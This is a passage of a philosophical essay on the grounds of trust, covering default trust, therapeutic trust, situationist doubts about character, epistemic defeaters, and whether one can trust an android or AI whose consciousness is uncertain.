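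Both sides agree that the patient should stop believing the man at the desk if he is plainly drunk. They disagree about what justifies her belief when she notices nothing wrong. Defenders of the default say she was already entitled to believe him and nothing has removed that entitlement. Fricker says she may believe him because she was alert and would have noticed a problem. The difference is clearer if the man has gone to lunch and left a printed card that reads "Doctors start at eight". Burge's principle still entitles her to believe the card. On Fricker's view, she has no speaker to observe, so she must rely on what she knows about clinics and the people who put up cards in them.

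Monitoring also tests competence better than it tests sincerity. Simmel pointed out that people, unlike anything else we try to know, can deliberately hide the truth about themselves. A practised liar seems normal too. The patient would probably learn more by asking herself whether the man would gain anything by misleading her about opening hours, which she can do without studying his face.

Some philosophers argue that trust is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the truster can't describe that process or give reasons for trusting. Carter, in *On Behalf of a Bi-Level Account of Trust*, similarly treats trusting well as a competence, like driving or archery. A person has it if her trust would succeed often enough when she is in a normal state of mind, nobody has tricked her into trusting, and the risks are ordinary. In one of his examples, Inspector Pazzi is hunting an art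 thief and relies on a museum curator, Dr Fell, who has always been trustworthy. Pazzi doesn't know that the thief is Fell's lover, or that Fell decides by flipping a coin not to betray him. Carter concludes that Pazzi trusts competently, but that his trust succeeds because of the coin and not because of his competence. Pazzi's ignorance of Fell's mind didn't make his trust unreasonable, but it meant that luck could decide whether Fell betrayed him without Pazzi realizing it.

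Simpson argues that trust should normally follow the evidence, but that it is rational to begin by trusting someone who invites it, because our practices of trust and distrust work to make people trustworthy. As long as those practices function, trust is a good starting assumption, though evidence about a particular person can overturn it. This default therefore depends on facts about a society, so the same readiness to believe strangers could be sensible in one city and reckless in another. Karen Jones likewise holds that the right default varies with the social climate and the subject. Starting from trust need not make people easy to fool, and Simpson cites 2010 research by Nancy Carter and Mark Weber in which people who generally trusted others were better at detecting lies.

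### Trust that runs ahead of the evidence

Simpson shows that withholding trust can be an insult, as when a visitor asks you the way to the station, thanks you, and immediately asks the person beside you the same question. Because trust expresses respect, people sometimes feel that they ought to trust more than the evidence requires, but this feeling is not evidence that the other person is reliable.

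H. J. N. Horsburgh, who wrote about therapeutic trust in 1960, had a more practical reason for trusting people who have not earned it. He thought distrust discourages people so badly that we have a general duty to trust, though other considerations can outweigh it. In one of Holton's examples, a shopkeeper puts a man convicted of petty theft in charge of the till. She has good reason to think he might steal, but if everybody refuses to trust him because of his past, he will never get back into society. The parents who lend their teenager the car are in a similar position.

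Victoria McGeer, who gives the example of the car, argues that such trust can be rational by the ordinary standard of whether the other person will do what he is trusted to do. The truster's hope can change how the trustee sees himself, and he may then try to live up to it. Suppose the shopkeeper thinks there is a 60% chance that the man would be honest if she watched him all day, and an 85% chance if she gave him the keys and left him alone. She should use the 85% when deciding whether to trust him, because her trust would affect what he does, even though the evidence about his past is the same in both cases.

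Pettit described a mechanism that could produce this effect. People want others to think well of them. An act of trust shows the trustee that the truster thinks well of him, and he will lose her good opinion if he fails her, so he gains a new motive to comply. Economists have taken up a related idea. In *Trust Responsiveness. On the Dynamics of Fiduciary Interactions*, Pelligra (2010) proposes that responsiveness to trust explains behaviour that is still a puzzle in traditional game theory.

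A truster who relies on Pettit's mechanism needs to think that the trustee cares about her esteem, which is a psychological trait, but not that he is kind or honest. The mechanism replaces a view about one man's character with an assumption about nearly everyone, which is much easier to justify. It works less well on people who don't care what a stranger thinks of them. Also, if trust involves counting on the other person's goodwill, a truster who knowingly uses the mechanism to exploit his vanity isn't trusting him.

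Paul Faulkner applies a similar idea to testimony. If the patient depends on the man's word about Thursday and expects her dependence to move him to tell the truth, her trust itself gives her a reason to believe him. This reason concerns what he ought to do given her dependence, and does not come from evidence about what he will do.

Trust can also resist evidence the truster already has. Judith Baker argued in 1987 that people who trust a friend tend to discount what counts against him, and that this can be rational. McGeer's example comes from *Middlemarch*, in which plausible rumours spread that the young doctor Lydgate took a bribe. Two of Dorothea's friends want to wait for him to produce evidence that clears him, but she insists on believing he is innocent. On McGeer's reading, doubting him would mean giving up the friendship. Arnon Keren explains this resistance by suggesting that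 a reason to trust someone is partly a reason against taking precautions, such as checking up on him or going over the evidence. If Dorothea investigated Lydgate before deciding whether to believe him, she would be treating him as a suspect.

Pamela Hieronymi objects that the benefits of trusting someone have no bearing on whether he is trustworthy. The shopkeeper may have excellent reasons to hand over the keys, but the good it would do the man is not evidence that he is honest. For Hieronymi, full trust includes believing that the other person is trustworthy. If the shopkeeper lacks this belief, she is only acting as if she trusted the man, and he could fairly complain if he found out. Similarly, most teenagers would prefer that their parents lend them the car because they drive carefully, not as moral training.

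Some philosophers reply that trust doesn't require belief. Holton describes a drama exercise in which a player closes her eyes and falls backwards for the others to catch her. She decides to trust them without already believing that they will. Karen Frost-Arnold allows trust to be either a belief or an acceptance, which is a supposition adopted in order to decide what to do. If the word is used this broadly, Hieronymi's objection shows that there are different kinds of trust, and that reasons for one kind may not support another.

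Her objection counts against trusting someone for the sake of the friendship, and against Faulkner unless people usually respond as they ought. It does not refute McGeer and Pettit's claim that trust changes how people behave, because a prediction that someone will respond well to trust is evidence about what he will do. Simpson similarly argues that trust should follow the evidence when the truster wants a good outcome, but may go beyond it when she wants to show respect or keep a friend. He thinks the main case for this is repairing trust after a betrayal. The patient wants her letter to arrive and stay private, and she has no friendship with the man at the desk to protect, so she would be foolish to ignore a warning about him the way Dorothea ignores the rumours.

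### Roles, sanctions and reputation

Much of the patient's evidence isn't about the man's mind. Simmel thought this was typical of modern life. A merchant selling grain needs to know only whether the buyer can pay. Custom, institutions and public opinion constrain both of them, so "certain externalities" are enough for confidence. Simmel called the members of an organisation with a specific purpose psychologically anonymous, above all when they only contribute money, because their motives for joining make no difference to the other members. But if the merchant takes on a business partner, he has to know the partner's moral standards, how companionable he is, and whether he is daring or prudent.

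Strangers can tell from a person's role what he is supposed to do and that he has probably been trained and selected to do it. Sanctions give him a reason to do it. If he doesn't, others can learn of it through his reputation, so a new patient can benefit from what earlier patients found out. Simpson borrows an example from Onora O'Neill about a patient who knows that her doctor finds her irritating but still trusts him to use proper professional judgement. His feelings about her don't matter much to what she is trusting him to do.

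*Is hallucination really why AI cannot be trusted?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers the hypothesis that groups, rather than insight into other minds, make trust possible. People cannot look into one another's minds, it argues, but they can trust each other because members of a group notice misconduct, resent it and punish it without anyone organising this. The essay cites experiments that Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2002, in which people spent their own money to punish cheats and got no material return. Cooperation held up when such punishment was available and collapsed when it was not. The essay adds that a single betrayal can outweigh a long record of honesty, while a single failure does less damage to a reputation for competence.

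The experiments support the claim that punishment sustains cooperation, but they do not rule out a role for insight into other minds. Simmel's account of friends and business partners suggests that such insight contributes a good deal. Groups also do not protect everyone equally. *The Topology of Communities of Trust* warns that communities of trust can isolate themselves and come to distrust outsiders. If everyone at the clinic has known each other for years, the staff may punish a colleague who betrays one of them but overlook one who is careless with a newcomer's letter.

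Sanctions also work only on people who mind them. The threat of dismissal means little to someone about to leave the job, as does the threat of disgrace to someone without shame. So the patient who relies on sanctions still makes a psychological assumption, that the man she is trusting has ordinary fears and wants to keep his job. This is a safe assumption about most people, and she can make it without knowing anything about him in particular.

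Philosophers and social scientists disagree about whether this is still trust in the person. The economist Oliver Williamson thought that calculation displaces trust, and he reserved the word for family, friends and lovers. On his view, the patient merely relies on the man's self-interest. Simpson finds this much too narrow. He describes rival oligarchs who agree to raise prices together. They feel no affection for each other and act out of cold calculation, but the one who moves first has to trust the rest to follow. For Simpson, a motive is compatible with trust if the person still cooperates freely and not under threat. This condition doesn't clearly settle the case of a receptionist who took his job freely but follows its rules because he would otherwise lose it.

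The answer may differ for each part of what the patient has asked the man to do. If the letter doesn't arrive, the doctor will ask for it on Thursday and the clinic can find out who had it. So the patient can rely mostly on the clinic for the delivery. But the man could also read the letter at his desk, put it back in the envelope and mention the diagnosis to a friend months later, and probably nobody would trace it to him. The clinic's sanctions protect her much less against this, so she depends more on what he is like. Simmel thought that knowledge of the situation and knowledge of the person make up for each other, so people need to know more about the person when the situation gives them less assurance. The patient could ask a nurse about the man or accept the risk.

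## Could we still trust people if they had no stable character?

Suppose the patient asks a nurse about the man at the desk, and the nurse says he is very discreet. The patient would probably take this to mean that he will keep her diagnosis to himself in the pub as well as at work. Situationists would say she has little reason to think so. They believe that small changes in situation drive what people do, so people rarely have character traits that show across many kinds of situation. If situationists are right, much of our trust in one another assumes a trait that most people lack.

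### Stability without consistency

The philosopher John Doris sets out the view in *Character and Consistency*, a chapter of his 2002 book *Lack of Character*. He distinguishes stable conduct from consistent conduct. A person's conduct is stable if she behaves the same way whenever she faces the same kind of situation. It is consistent if she also behaves that way in very different situations, including ones that make it difficult. The man at the desk is stably discreet if he never gossips at work. To be consistently discreet, he would also have to keep quiet when he is drunk or when a friend begs him for news. A global trait requires both stability and consistency, while a local trait requires only stability within a narrow kind of situation.

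Doris accepts that people have local traits, but he thinks these are very narrow. Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, imagines someone who reliably helps a stranger pick up dropped papers after finding a dime in a phone booth, and reliably walks on after finding no change there. To have a global trait such as honesty, by his standard, a person need only be much more likely than chance to behave honestly. We learn most about her from situations in which many other people would not behave honestly. We learn very little about a man if he keeps quiet while his manager is standing behind him.

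Gilbert Harman went further and wrote in 1999 that there may be "no such thing as character". But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016), Harman and Doris conclude only that most people lack the traditional virtues and vices, which leaves room for a few who have them. Maria Merritt, also a situationist, thinks people can behave well for years, but only while those around them expect and support it. This would explain why our acquaintances seem to have settled characters. We usually meet them in the same few places and attribute their consistent behavior to an inner trait, a mistake psychologists call the fundamental attribution error.

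### Dimes, sermons and a lawn mower

Much of the evidence concerns helping strangers. In a 1972 study by Isen and Levin, some callers at a shopping-centre phone booth found a dime that the experimenters had left in the coin-return slot. As each caller left, someone working for the experimenters dropped a folder of papers in the way. Doris reports that 14 of the 16 people who had found a dime helped, compared with 1 of the 25 who had not.

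Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, studied 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary. Each student prepared a short talk, either on the parable of the Good Samaritan or on jobs for seminary students, and then walked to another building to record it. An assistant told some that they were late, others to go straight over, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way they passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed twice and groaned. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered some help, compared with 45% of the middle group and 10% of those who were late. The topic of the talk made no significant difference, and several students on their way to discuss the Good Samaritan stepped over the man.

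*Environmental Noise Level as a Determinant of Helping Behavior* (Mathews and Canon, 1975) reports two experiments in which men were less likely to help when there was loud noise. In the first, a man carrying two heavy boxes on a residential street dropped some books in front of 80 male passers-by, one at a time. For half of them, he wore a cast on his arm. When the street was quiet, 80% helped him with the cast and 20% helped him without it. When an assistant ran an unmuffled lawn mower nearby, only 15% and 10% did. Hurrying away from the noise does not seem to be the only reason, because helping also fell, from 72% to 37%, in a laboratory version with 52 men who were sitting in a waiting room and could not have left any sooner by refusing to help.

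In Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, participants believed they were giving someone in another room a stronger electric shock for each wrong answer in a test. In one version, 80% went to at least 270 volts, at which point the other person was screaming and demanding to be let out, and 65% went all the way to 450. But when two experimenters gave contradictory orders at 150 volts, participants stopped there or one step later.

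Situationists argue that a compassionate person would respond to how much help someone needs, and that finding a dime or running a few minutes late should hardly matter. Their case doesn't rest on how badly people behaved, since most behaved well in some conditions. Darley and Batson sent each student past the slumped man only once, so they did not observe anyone being inconsistent. But they assigned the students to groups at random, so the results suggest that around half of them would have helped if they had time but walked past if they were late. In 1928, Hartshorne and May, who had tested the same schoolchildren in different situations, reported that those who were honest in one situation were not particularly likely to be honest in another.

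### How good is the evidence?

Some of these studies are now in doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions replication problems with the dime study, but adds that many other studies have found a similar effect of mood on helping. Situationists also used to cite Philip Zimbardo's Stanford prison experiment, in which college students playing guards became cruel and abusive. Critics have since raised such serious concerns about the experiment that some want it removed from psychology textbooks.

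The seminary study is also small. Its percentages imply that only ten students were in the late group and just one of them helped, so two or three more helpers would have made the result much less striking. Studies of real emergencies suggest that victims usually get help. In 2019, Philpot and colleagues analysed 219 CCTV recordings of public aggression in three countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in 91% of cases. But on average, fewer than 4 of about 16 bystanders stepped in, so most individuals did nothing.

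In *A plague on both your houses*, Alfano argues that the effects most damaging to the idea of character replicate poorly or not at all. In these effects, something that gives nobody a reason to act, such as a subliminal hint of coldness, seems to change how people treat each other. The failed replications he cites mostly concern such hints and the framing of questions, so they do not directly refute the studies of hurry or obedience. He also reports research in which eight features of situations accounted for 24–74% of the variation in people's behaviour, while personality traits accounted for 3–18%. Situations therefore matter a great deal, but the eight features include things a thoughtful person would expect to influence people, such as having a job to do, being able to deceive someone, and the presence of potential romantic partners.

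None of the experiments on helping tested whether people do what someone has trusted them to do. Darley and Batson pointed out that the late students were hurrying because an experimenter was depending on them, and concluded that "conflict, rather than callousness" could explain why they didn't stop. The students who walked past the man in the doorway failed to help a stranger while doing what the experimenter was counting on them to do. Darley and Batson also thought that personality influences considered decisions more than instant ones. Among the students who did help, those with strongly orthodox beliefs were more likely to persist with their own plan for helping, such as taking the man for coffee, after he had said he was all right. Character has much more time to influence whether someone keeps a diagnosis private for months than whether they stop to help in an alley.

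### Macaroons and babysitters

Suppose, though, that situationism is true. D'Cruz (2015), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Moral Consequence of Consistency*, argues that anyone who really believed it would have to stop trusting people. His argument has roughly five steps:

1. Trusting someone involves making yourself vulnerable to betrayal, and being optimistic that he is able and committed to do what you trust him to do.
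2. This optimism requires believing that he has a capacity for robust dispositions, which means that he can come through even if the situation changes, unless the change would excuse him.
3. A situationist does not believe that people in general have this capacity.
4. She will therefore protect herself against their failures, and she will have no grounds for resentment when they fail or for gratitude when they succeed.
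5. Someone who treats everyone like this may rely on people, but she does not trust them.

D'Cruz calls this self-protection hedging. In his example, Ingrid has promised her dinner guests macaroons, and Seth promises her not to eat the last few. On the way home she buys ice cream, just in case. D'Cruz takes this as good evidence that she doesn't trust him. She may think he is too weak-willed to keep the promise or doesn't care enough about keeping his word. Doris himself recommends a hedge to married people whose flirtatious colleagues invite them to dinner. He says they may sincerely value fidelity but should doubt that they will act on it after some wine, so they should decline.

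People can hedge without distrusting anyone. The patient who uploaded a second copy of her letter may have been worried about a burst pipe rather than the man. People who trust their spouses completely still buy life insurance. D'Cruz's point holds only when the precaution is against the trusted person's failure, and even then it depends on the stakes. Ingrid could be almost sure of Seth and still buy the ice cream if one of the guests was her boss.

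The babysitter example supports the second step. Suppose you think your babysitter would neglect your child if her friends came round. D'Cruz says you don't really trust her, even if her friends live in a distant country and will almost certainly never visit. A visit might be as unlikely as her having an aneurysm, but you would be indignant only if she neglected the child because of her friends. Someone who cared only about how likely the child was to be safe would have no reason to treat the two dangers differently. Trust therefore depends partly on what you think someone would do in situations that will probably never happen.

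This is persuasive about the babysitter, but it doesn't show how wide the range of situations has to be. Almost anyone would abandon a task under some pressure, and we trust people anyway. D'Cruz handles this by setting aside changes that excuse the person, so much depends on what counts as an excuse. A threat to the babysitter's own family would excuse her leaving, but boredom would not.

The fourth step is the weakest. Situationists say that most people don't behave consistently, but it doesn't follow that they can't. One of the late students stopped, and the others presumably could have too. A situationist could therefore predict that the babysitter probably won't ignore her friends, but still think she ought to and resent her if she doesn't. The parents who lend their teenager the car similarly combine a low expectation with a high standard. D'Cruz would answer that we don't notice many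 situational influences, and that it makes little sense to hold people to a standard that such influences can prevent them from meeting. This is a fair point about the lawn mower, but it is less convincing about Milgram's participants because they could hear the screams.

### Trusting people only in familiar situations

A situationist could try to keep a more modest kind of trust, based on local traits, which D'Cruz calls "s-trust". Seth has never let Ingrid down when she was entertaining, so she could trust him about dinner parties without assuming anything about how he behaves elsewhere. This might even be an improvement, since people tend to trust too broadly. A colleague who is always punctual for department meetings may often be late driving your children to day care.

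D'Cruz replies that s-trust is much narrower than ordinary cautious trust. We often trust a friend's discretion except when she has been drinking, because we know drink is the problem. But if a dime, the noise of a mower or the smell of baked bread can change what people do, nobody can list the situations that matter. Seth has been reliable at other dinners, but tonight the temptation may be macaroons, his blood sugar may be low, or a guest may remind him of his mother. Neither he nor Ingrid could know beforehand that this would matter. D'Cruz thinks it makes no sense to claim to trust someone while making an exception for a long list of unknown pressures.

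A situationist could reply that local traits are broader than this and that people can learn where their limits lie. D'Cruz thinks this would give up most of what made situationism distinctive, but it fits the evidence Alfano describes rather well. If people are moved mainly by duty, enjoyment and the chance to deceive, a truster can anticipate many of the situations that matter without knowing details such as a person's blood sugar. Similarly, the psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver argued in 2005 that fear of embarrassment explains much of the behaviour in these experiments. A truster can easily think of occasions when someone might be embarrassed to keep a promise.

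A local trait would be enough for part of what the patient wants. The man passes letters to doctors every day from the same desk, and she needs him to do it once more. But she also needs him not to repeat her diagnosis to anyone, anywhere, including in situations the nurse has never seen. Merritt would advise looking at what his surroundings encourage, for example whether the people he spends time with disapprove of gossip about patients.

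Another reply uses Pettit's idea that being trusted makes people more reliable because they want others to think well of them. If this desire were strong enough, it could keep someone reliable across many situations. D'Cruz objects that this too would be a major revision of situationism, and that we don't owe gratitude to people who are reliable because they want to be admired. The second objection seems too strict, since the patient might well thank a man who kept her secret partly because he wanted her good opinion.

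### Richer accounts of character

Kamtekar (2004), in *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character*, argues that the experiments test for the wrong thing, namely isolated habits, such as helping, that work independently of how a person reasons. In traditional virtue ethics, character is a person's whole set of desires, beliefs, goals and values, and it is more consistent the better these fit together. Conduct that looks inconsistent to an observer may therefore make sense given what the person cares about. A student who walks past a sick man because he has promised to be somewhere may be acting on the same values that make him stop on another day.

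The psychologist Walter Mischel and his colleagues observed children at a summer camp and found that each child's behaviour changed from one situation to the next, but in a stable pattern. For example, one child would become verbally aggressive when a peer teased him, and another would not. People who know a friend well often know such a pattern, for instance that he is kind except when he feels criticised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that Mischel's model is compatible with people having only local traits and does not show that most people have virtues.

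Aristotelians often say that real virtue is rare, so the experiments don't refute their theory. This may save the theory, but it does little to justify everyday trust. People need to trust babysitters and receptionists, not just the few who are truly virtuous. D'Cruz points out that they would also have to be able to identify those few.

Whole Trait Theory, which the psychologist William Fleeson and his colleagues developed, is more helpful here. It accepts that people's behaviour varies a great deal between situations, but treats a trait as the overall pattern of that behaviour, together with the goals and self-image that produce it. Suppose the man at the desk keeps 19 of every 20 secrets and a colleague keeps 12. The man is more discreet, so the patient has good reason to prefer him. *Virtues, vices, and situations* (2016) similarly argues that having a character trait is a matter of degree.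 The evidence for Whole Trait Theory is better for ordinary personality traits, such as being outgoing, than for virtues. Alfano thinks Fleeson's findings show that most people's behaviour is predictable but at best moderately faithful to any virtue.

Moderate fidelity is probably enough for most trust. You can still trust a friend who has let you down twice in ten years, and you would still be hurt if she did it again. D'Cruz accepts that generally trustworthy people have lapses. The patient needs the man to be likely to resist the ordinary temptations to gossip, but doesn't need him to be discreet in every situation anyone could devise.

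Piovarchy, in *Situationism and trait-eliciting situations* (2023), argues that many of the experiments are not fair tests of character. Stress, ambiguity and unfamiliar surroundings can temporarily impair people's ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A person who fails in such conditions may have the trait but be unable to show it, just as a good singer may sing badly with a heavy cold. Sreenivasan, in *Errors about errors* (2002), also accepted the experimental data but argued that the situations did not adequately test anyone's traits. Darley and Batson's interviews fit Piovarchy's explanation. Almost all the hurried students later mentioned the man as possibly needing help, but many seem not to have realised this while they were near him. Mathews and Canon likewise thought that passers-by did not notice the cast because noise narrows attention.

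This reply also affects D'Cruz's argument. If hurry or noise impairs people's abilities, it may partly excuse them, and he requires only that trustworthy people do what they are trusted to do when they have no excuse. A situationist who accepted Piovarchy's explanation could go on trusting people and resenting their inexcusable failures. But an excused failure can still do harm. If the man at the desk leaves the letter on a counter because someone has collapsed in front of him, the patient it is about shouldn't feel betrayed, but anyone walking past can still read her diagnosis. Knowing that people have good characters therefore protects us less if situations often excuse their failures.

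### The cost of believing it

Also, most people who accept situationism probably go on trusting others. A psychologist may lecture on Milgram, then leave her daughter with a babysitter and feel betrayed if the babysitter goes out and leaves the girl alone. If so, accepting situationism does not destroy trust as thoroughly as D'Cruz suggests, perhaps because the psychologist does not think about her babysitter the way she thinks about experimental subjects.

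D'Cruz considers situationists who do this deliberately, keeping their theory out of their trusting relationships because trust is too valuable to lose. He thinks this would be irrational and sometimes negligent. Trusting a friend despite good evidence that people like her are unreliable, he says, is different from trusting her on incomplete evidence. The psychologist in the example is risking her daughter's safety as well as her own feelings. If she believes that most babysitters would fail under slight pressure, feeling trust does not make it justified. If she believes only that people are somewhat less consistent than they seem, her trust is easier to reconcile with that belief, and she might just ask the babysitter not to have friends round.

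D'Cruz argues that living by situationism would be unpleasant. This is not evidence that situationism is false, and he doesn't claim it is, though he doubts situationism on other grounds. He suggests that our habit of trusting people, without concluding that we were wrong to, is some evidence against it. But he immediately adds that a situationist could attribute our satisfaction with having trusted them to the fundamental attribution error.

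He also thinks this drawback can grow. People are trustworthy partly because they know someone is counting on them, and this motivates them less when they know that she has a backup plan. If the receptionist found out that the patient had uploaded a second copy because she expects any receptionist to fail her, he might take less care with the first.

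## When does learning that a trait is absent give a reason to stop trusting?

Whether or not situationists are right about people in general, we sometimes learn that a particular person lacks a trait we had taken for granted. Suppose a nurse tells the patient on Tuesday that the man at the desk is not honest. The letter is still in his drawer. Should the patient ask for it back?

### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

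Philosophers use the word "defeater" for new information that removes the justification a belief had. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, the idea arguably comes from law, where a contract can meet the usual conditions and still be void because of fraud.

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater. Graham and Lyons simplify his definitions in *The Structure of Defeat*. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a belief is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that one's grounds for the belief are inadequate. For example, if an object looks red, you are normally justified in believing that it is red. Learning that a red light is shining on it undercuts that justification. The object may still be red, but its appearance is no longer an adequate reason to believe so.

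Suppose the nurse says she heard the man read another patient's letter aloud at lunch. This rebuts the patient's belief that he will keep hers private. Suppose instead the nurse says that he doesn't work there and has borrowed his sister's badge. This undercuts the belief, because the badge was much of the patient's reason for relying on him. But it isn't in itself evidence that he gossips, so the patient has about as much reason to trust him as she would any stranger wearing a borrowed badge.

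Pollock's best-known definitions treat defeat as all or nothing. Graham and Lyons prefer a version in which a defeater can weaken a justification without destroying it, and that version suits trust better. Defeaters can also be defeated. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you see Tom Grabit steal a library book, but his mother says he was abroad and his identical twin was at the library. If you then learn that she is a compulsive liar and there is no twin, you can believe again that Tom stole the book. In the same way, the patient could trust the man again if she learned that the nurse had made up the story because of a grudge.

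A mere suspicion doesn't seem to give a reason to stop trusting. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey thinks that even a groundless doubt can defeat a justified belief, because holding both is irrational. Graham and Lyons reply that someone with strong evidence for a belief doesn't lose her justification because a brain tumour has given her a conflicting belief. Likewise, if the patient wakes up on Tuesday convinced for no reason that the man is a crook, she seems to have no new reason to take the letter back. But on Pollock's view, if the nurse gives her good evidence and she refuses to believe it, her trust still loses its justification.

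### Three roles an assumed trait can play

How much it matters to learn that a trait is absent depends on the role the trait played in the trust. The trait may have been evidence of how the trusted party would act. If the patient expected the man to keep quiet because she thought he was honest, learning that he isn't takes away that reason and probably also gives her some reason to expect him to talk.

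A trait can also help make betrayal possible. Suppose the patient had telephoned the clinic, and a friendly voice had promised to send the letter. She later learns that the voice was a recording, played while a machine prints and posts letters. The letter is still as likely to arrive. But a recording can't make a promise, so if the letter doesn't arrive, the recording can't have betrayed her, though the clinic might have.

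Philosophers disagree about which missing traits give a reason to stop trusting someone. On Baier's account, trust depends on goodwill, so John should stop trusting his false friend Charlie with a secret when he learns that Charlie dislikes him, even if the secret is safe. On Hawley's account, John should stop only if he learns that Charlie has no commitment to keep it.

Finally, the patient's trust may not depend on the assumption. She may have assumed that the receptionist enjoys his job. If he is bored, but bored receptionists are as careful with letters as cheerful ones, learning this gives her no reason to stop trusting him. She might still have mentioned his cheerfulness if someone had asked why she trusted him, since people don't always know which of their assumptions matter. She could test whether this one does by asking herself if she would have expected him to behave differently,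 or thought he owed her less, had she known from the start that he was bored.

### Working the numbers

Suppose an honest receptionist keeps his word 98% of the time and a dishonest one 70% of the time. The dishonest one does fairly well because most days nobody offers him anything for a letter. The patient thinks it 90% likely that the man is honest, so she should expect him to keep his word with a probability of

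0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 70% = 95.2%.

If she becomes certain that he is dishonest, the figure falls to 70%. If the nurse's story only reduces her confidence in his honesty to 50%, it falls to 84%. Proof that he was honest would have raised it by just 2.8 percentage points, to 98%. So a trait the patient hardly thinks about while she assumes he has it can matter a great deal once she learns he lacks it.

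Whether she should take the letter back also depends on the stakes. Suppose that, compared with not using him, a failure would be nine times as bad for her as a success would be good. Then relying on him makes sense only if he is more than 90% likely to keep his word, so the discovery should change her mind. If a failure would be only as bad as a success would be good, anything over 50% is enough, and she can leave the letter where it is. In that case she may no longer trust him, but it still makes sense to rely on him.

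Now suppose the man at the clinic instead drops sealed letters into a pneumatic tube that carries them straight to the doctor's office. The tube jams now and then, so 95% of letters arrive on time, whoever is at the desk. The patient should expect that rate both before and after she learns that he is dishonest, because the tube, which she understands, produces it whether or not he is honest.

### A teacher and a liar who get it right

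Two of Lackey's cases are useful tests, though she devised them for another purpose. Philosophy Now's *Learning from Words* explains that, on the dominant view, hearers learn from a speaker's beliefs, which her words merely express. Lackey thinks they learn from the words. If she is right, a speaker can give others knowledge of something the speaker doesn't believe.

Stella is a devout Christian who teaches evolution at school but doesn't believe it. In Zimmerman's (2008) review of Lackey's *Learning from Words*, she admits that the evidence against the Genesis story is overwhelming but believes the story on faith. She teaches the science to keep her religion out of the classroom. Her pupils seem to learn about evolution from her, even though they wrongly assume that she believes what she says.

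Suppose that on Monday her pupils find out only that she doesn't believe what she taught them. They should become less confident in it, because teachers who reject a claim usually have some reason to think it false. On Tuesday they learn why she rejects it and that she has carefully followed a sound textbook all year. This removes Monday's reason for doubt, because her lessons were accurate thanks to the textbook and her sense of duty, just as the letters arrived because of the tube.

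Zimmerman thinks that the pupils' assumption about Stella's beliefs mattered more than this. If she told them how much better faith had made her life, he argues, many of them might reasonably come to share it and give up what she had taught them. He concludes that their belief in evolution depended partly on thinking that she believed it too. But her reasons concern the benefits of believing Genesis, so they might persuade a pupil to change his mind without giving him any evidence against evolution. Zimmerman accepts that pupils who care about truth above all would not change their minds. He is more convincing when he says that liars and flatterers vastly outnumber people like Stella, so it is generally rational to reject what a speaker doesn't believe herself.

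In Lackey's other case, Bertha has a brain lesion that makes her mistake each animal on a certain list for the next one. A surgeon then alters the lesion so that whenever she means to name an animal on the list, she names the one before it. If the list runs "deer, horse, giraffe" and Bertha sees a deer, she takes it for a horse and says "deer". What she says about these animals is always true, but Lackey calls her a consistent liar because she never says what she believes.

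Someone who learned that Bertha was a liar would have good reason to stop listening to her, unless they also learned about the lesion, in which case they could keep using her reports. Faulkner (2009), in his review of *Learning from Words*, agrees that a listener could gain knowledge from Bertha, but only by treating her "as a thermometer". He doesn't count this as learning from testimony, because testimony is supposed to pass on what someone knows and Bertha knows nothing about these animals. He treats Stella differently, since her lessons connect the pupils to other people who do know about evolution. So the discovery about Bertha needn't make her less useful, but the listener would stop believing her and start reading her like an instrument.

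### A partner with a computer for a brain

A person might also discover that a friend or partner has no conscious experience. Agar (2019), in *How to Treat Machines that Might Have Minds*, imagines that you meet Sam on a dating site. After several months of exchanging messages and getting on very well, you find out that Sam is an android with a digital computer in place of a brain. Agar thinks you should now be less confident that Sam's loving words come with loving feelings. Your own case gives you some reason to believe that a biological brain can produce feelings, but no such reason to believe that a computer can.

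In Pollock's terms, what you have found undercuts your belief that Sam has feelings but does not rebut it. Rebutting it would take evidence that Sam has no feelings, which may be impossible to get. McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, argues that nobody can explain why any brain process comes with experience. Scientists can find out which processes accompany experience in humans and cautiously extend their findings to animals. But the findings don't show whether the same processes would produce experience in a computer or do so only in living things. McClelland concludes that even if a future AI had every proposed marker of consciousness, we should stay agnostic about whether it was conscious. He applies this only to hypothetical advanced systems and thinks it reasonable to doubt that the AI of his time was conscious.

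So you would probably have to decide about Sam without knowing whether Sam has feelings. That would hardly matter if you were counting on Sam only to feed the cat, and Sam had always fed it, but if you were counting on Sam to love you, feelings would be part of what you were counting on. Agar compares this with hiring a detective who reports a 70% chance that your partner is sincere. He suspects that many people would not accept a 30% chance that their partner feels nothing for them.

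Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, separates good conduct from experience more sharply. She supposes that engineers build AI systems that recognise moral reasons and act on them reliably, but have no experiences. She counts these systems as moral agents, but thinks it can still be right to prefer that a conscious agent make a moral decision. Her reason is that, unlike humans, these systems can't be wronged and don't feel emotions, not that humans decide better. She argues that this difference matters in relationships and for some forms of responsibility. A patient who learned that her excellent doctor was such a system would have no reason to expect worse decisions, but she might have wanted a doctor who could feel sorry about a mistake.

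### Danaher on behaviour and deception

The philosopher John Danaher would deny that you had learned much about Sam. He defends ethical behaviourism, the view that behaviour is the best evidence we have about another being's mental states, at least when we are deciding how to treat it. In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, he uses this view to argue that robots can have significant moral status if they are roughly "performatively equivalent" to beings that have it. In *Robot Betrayal*, he applies it to trust and deception. He argues that if a robot consistently acts as if it cares for you, you are justified in believing that it does, though he doesn't claim that caring is nothing more than behaviour.

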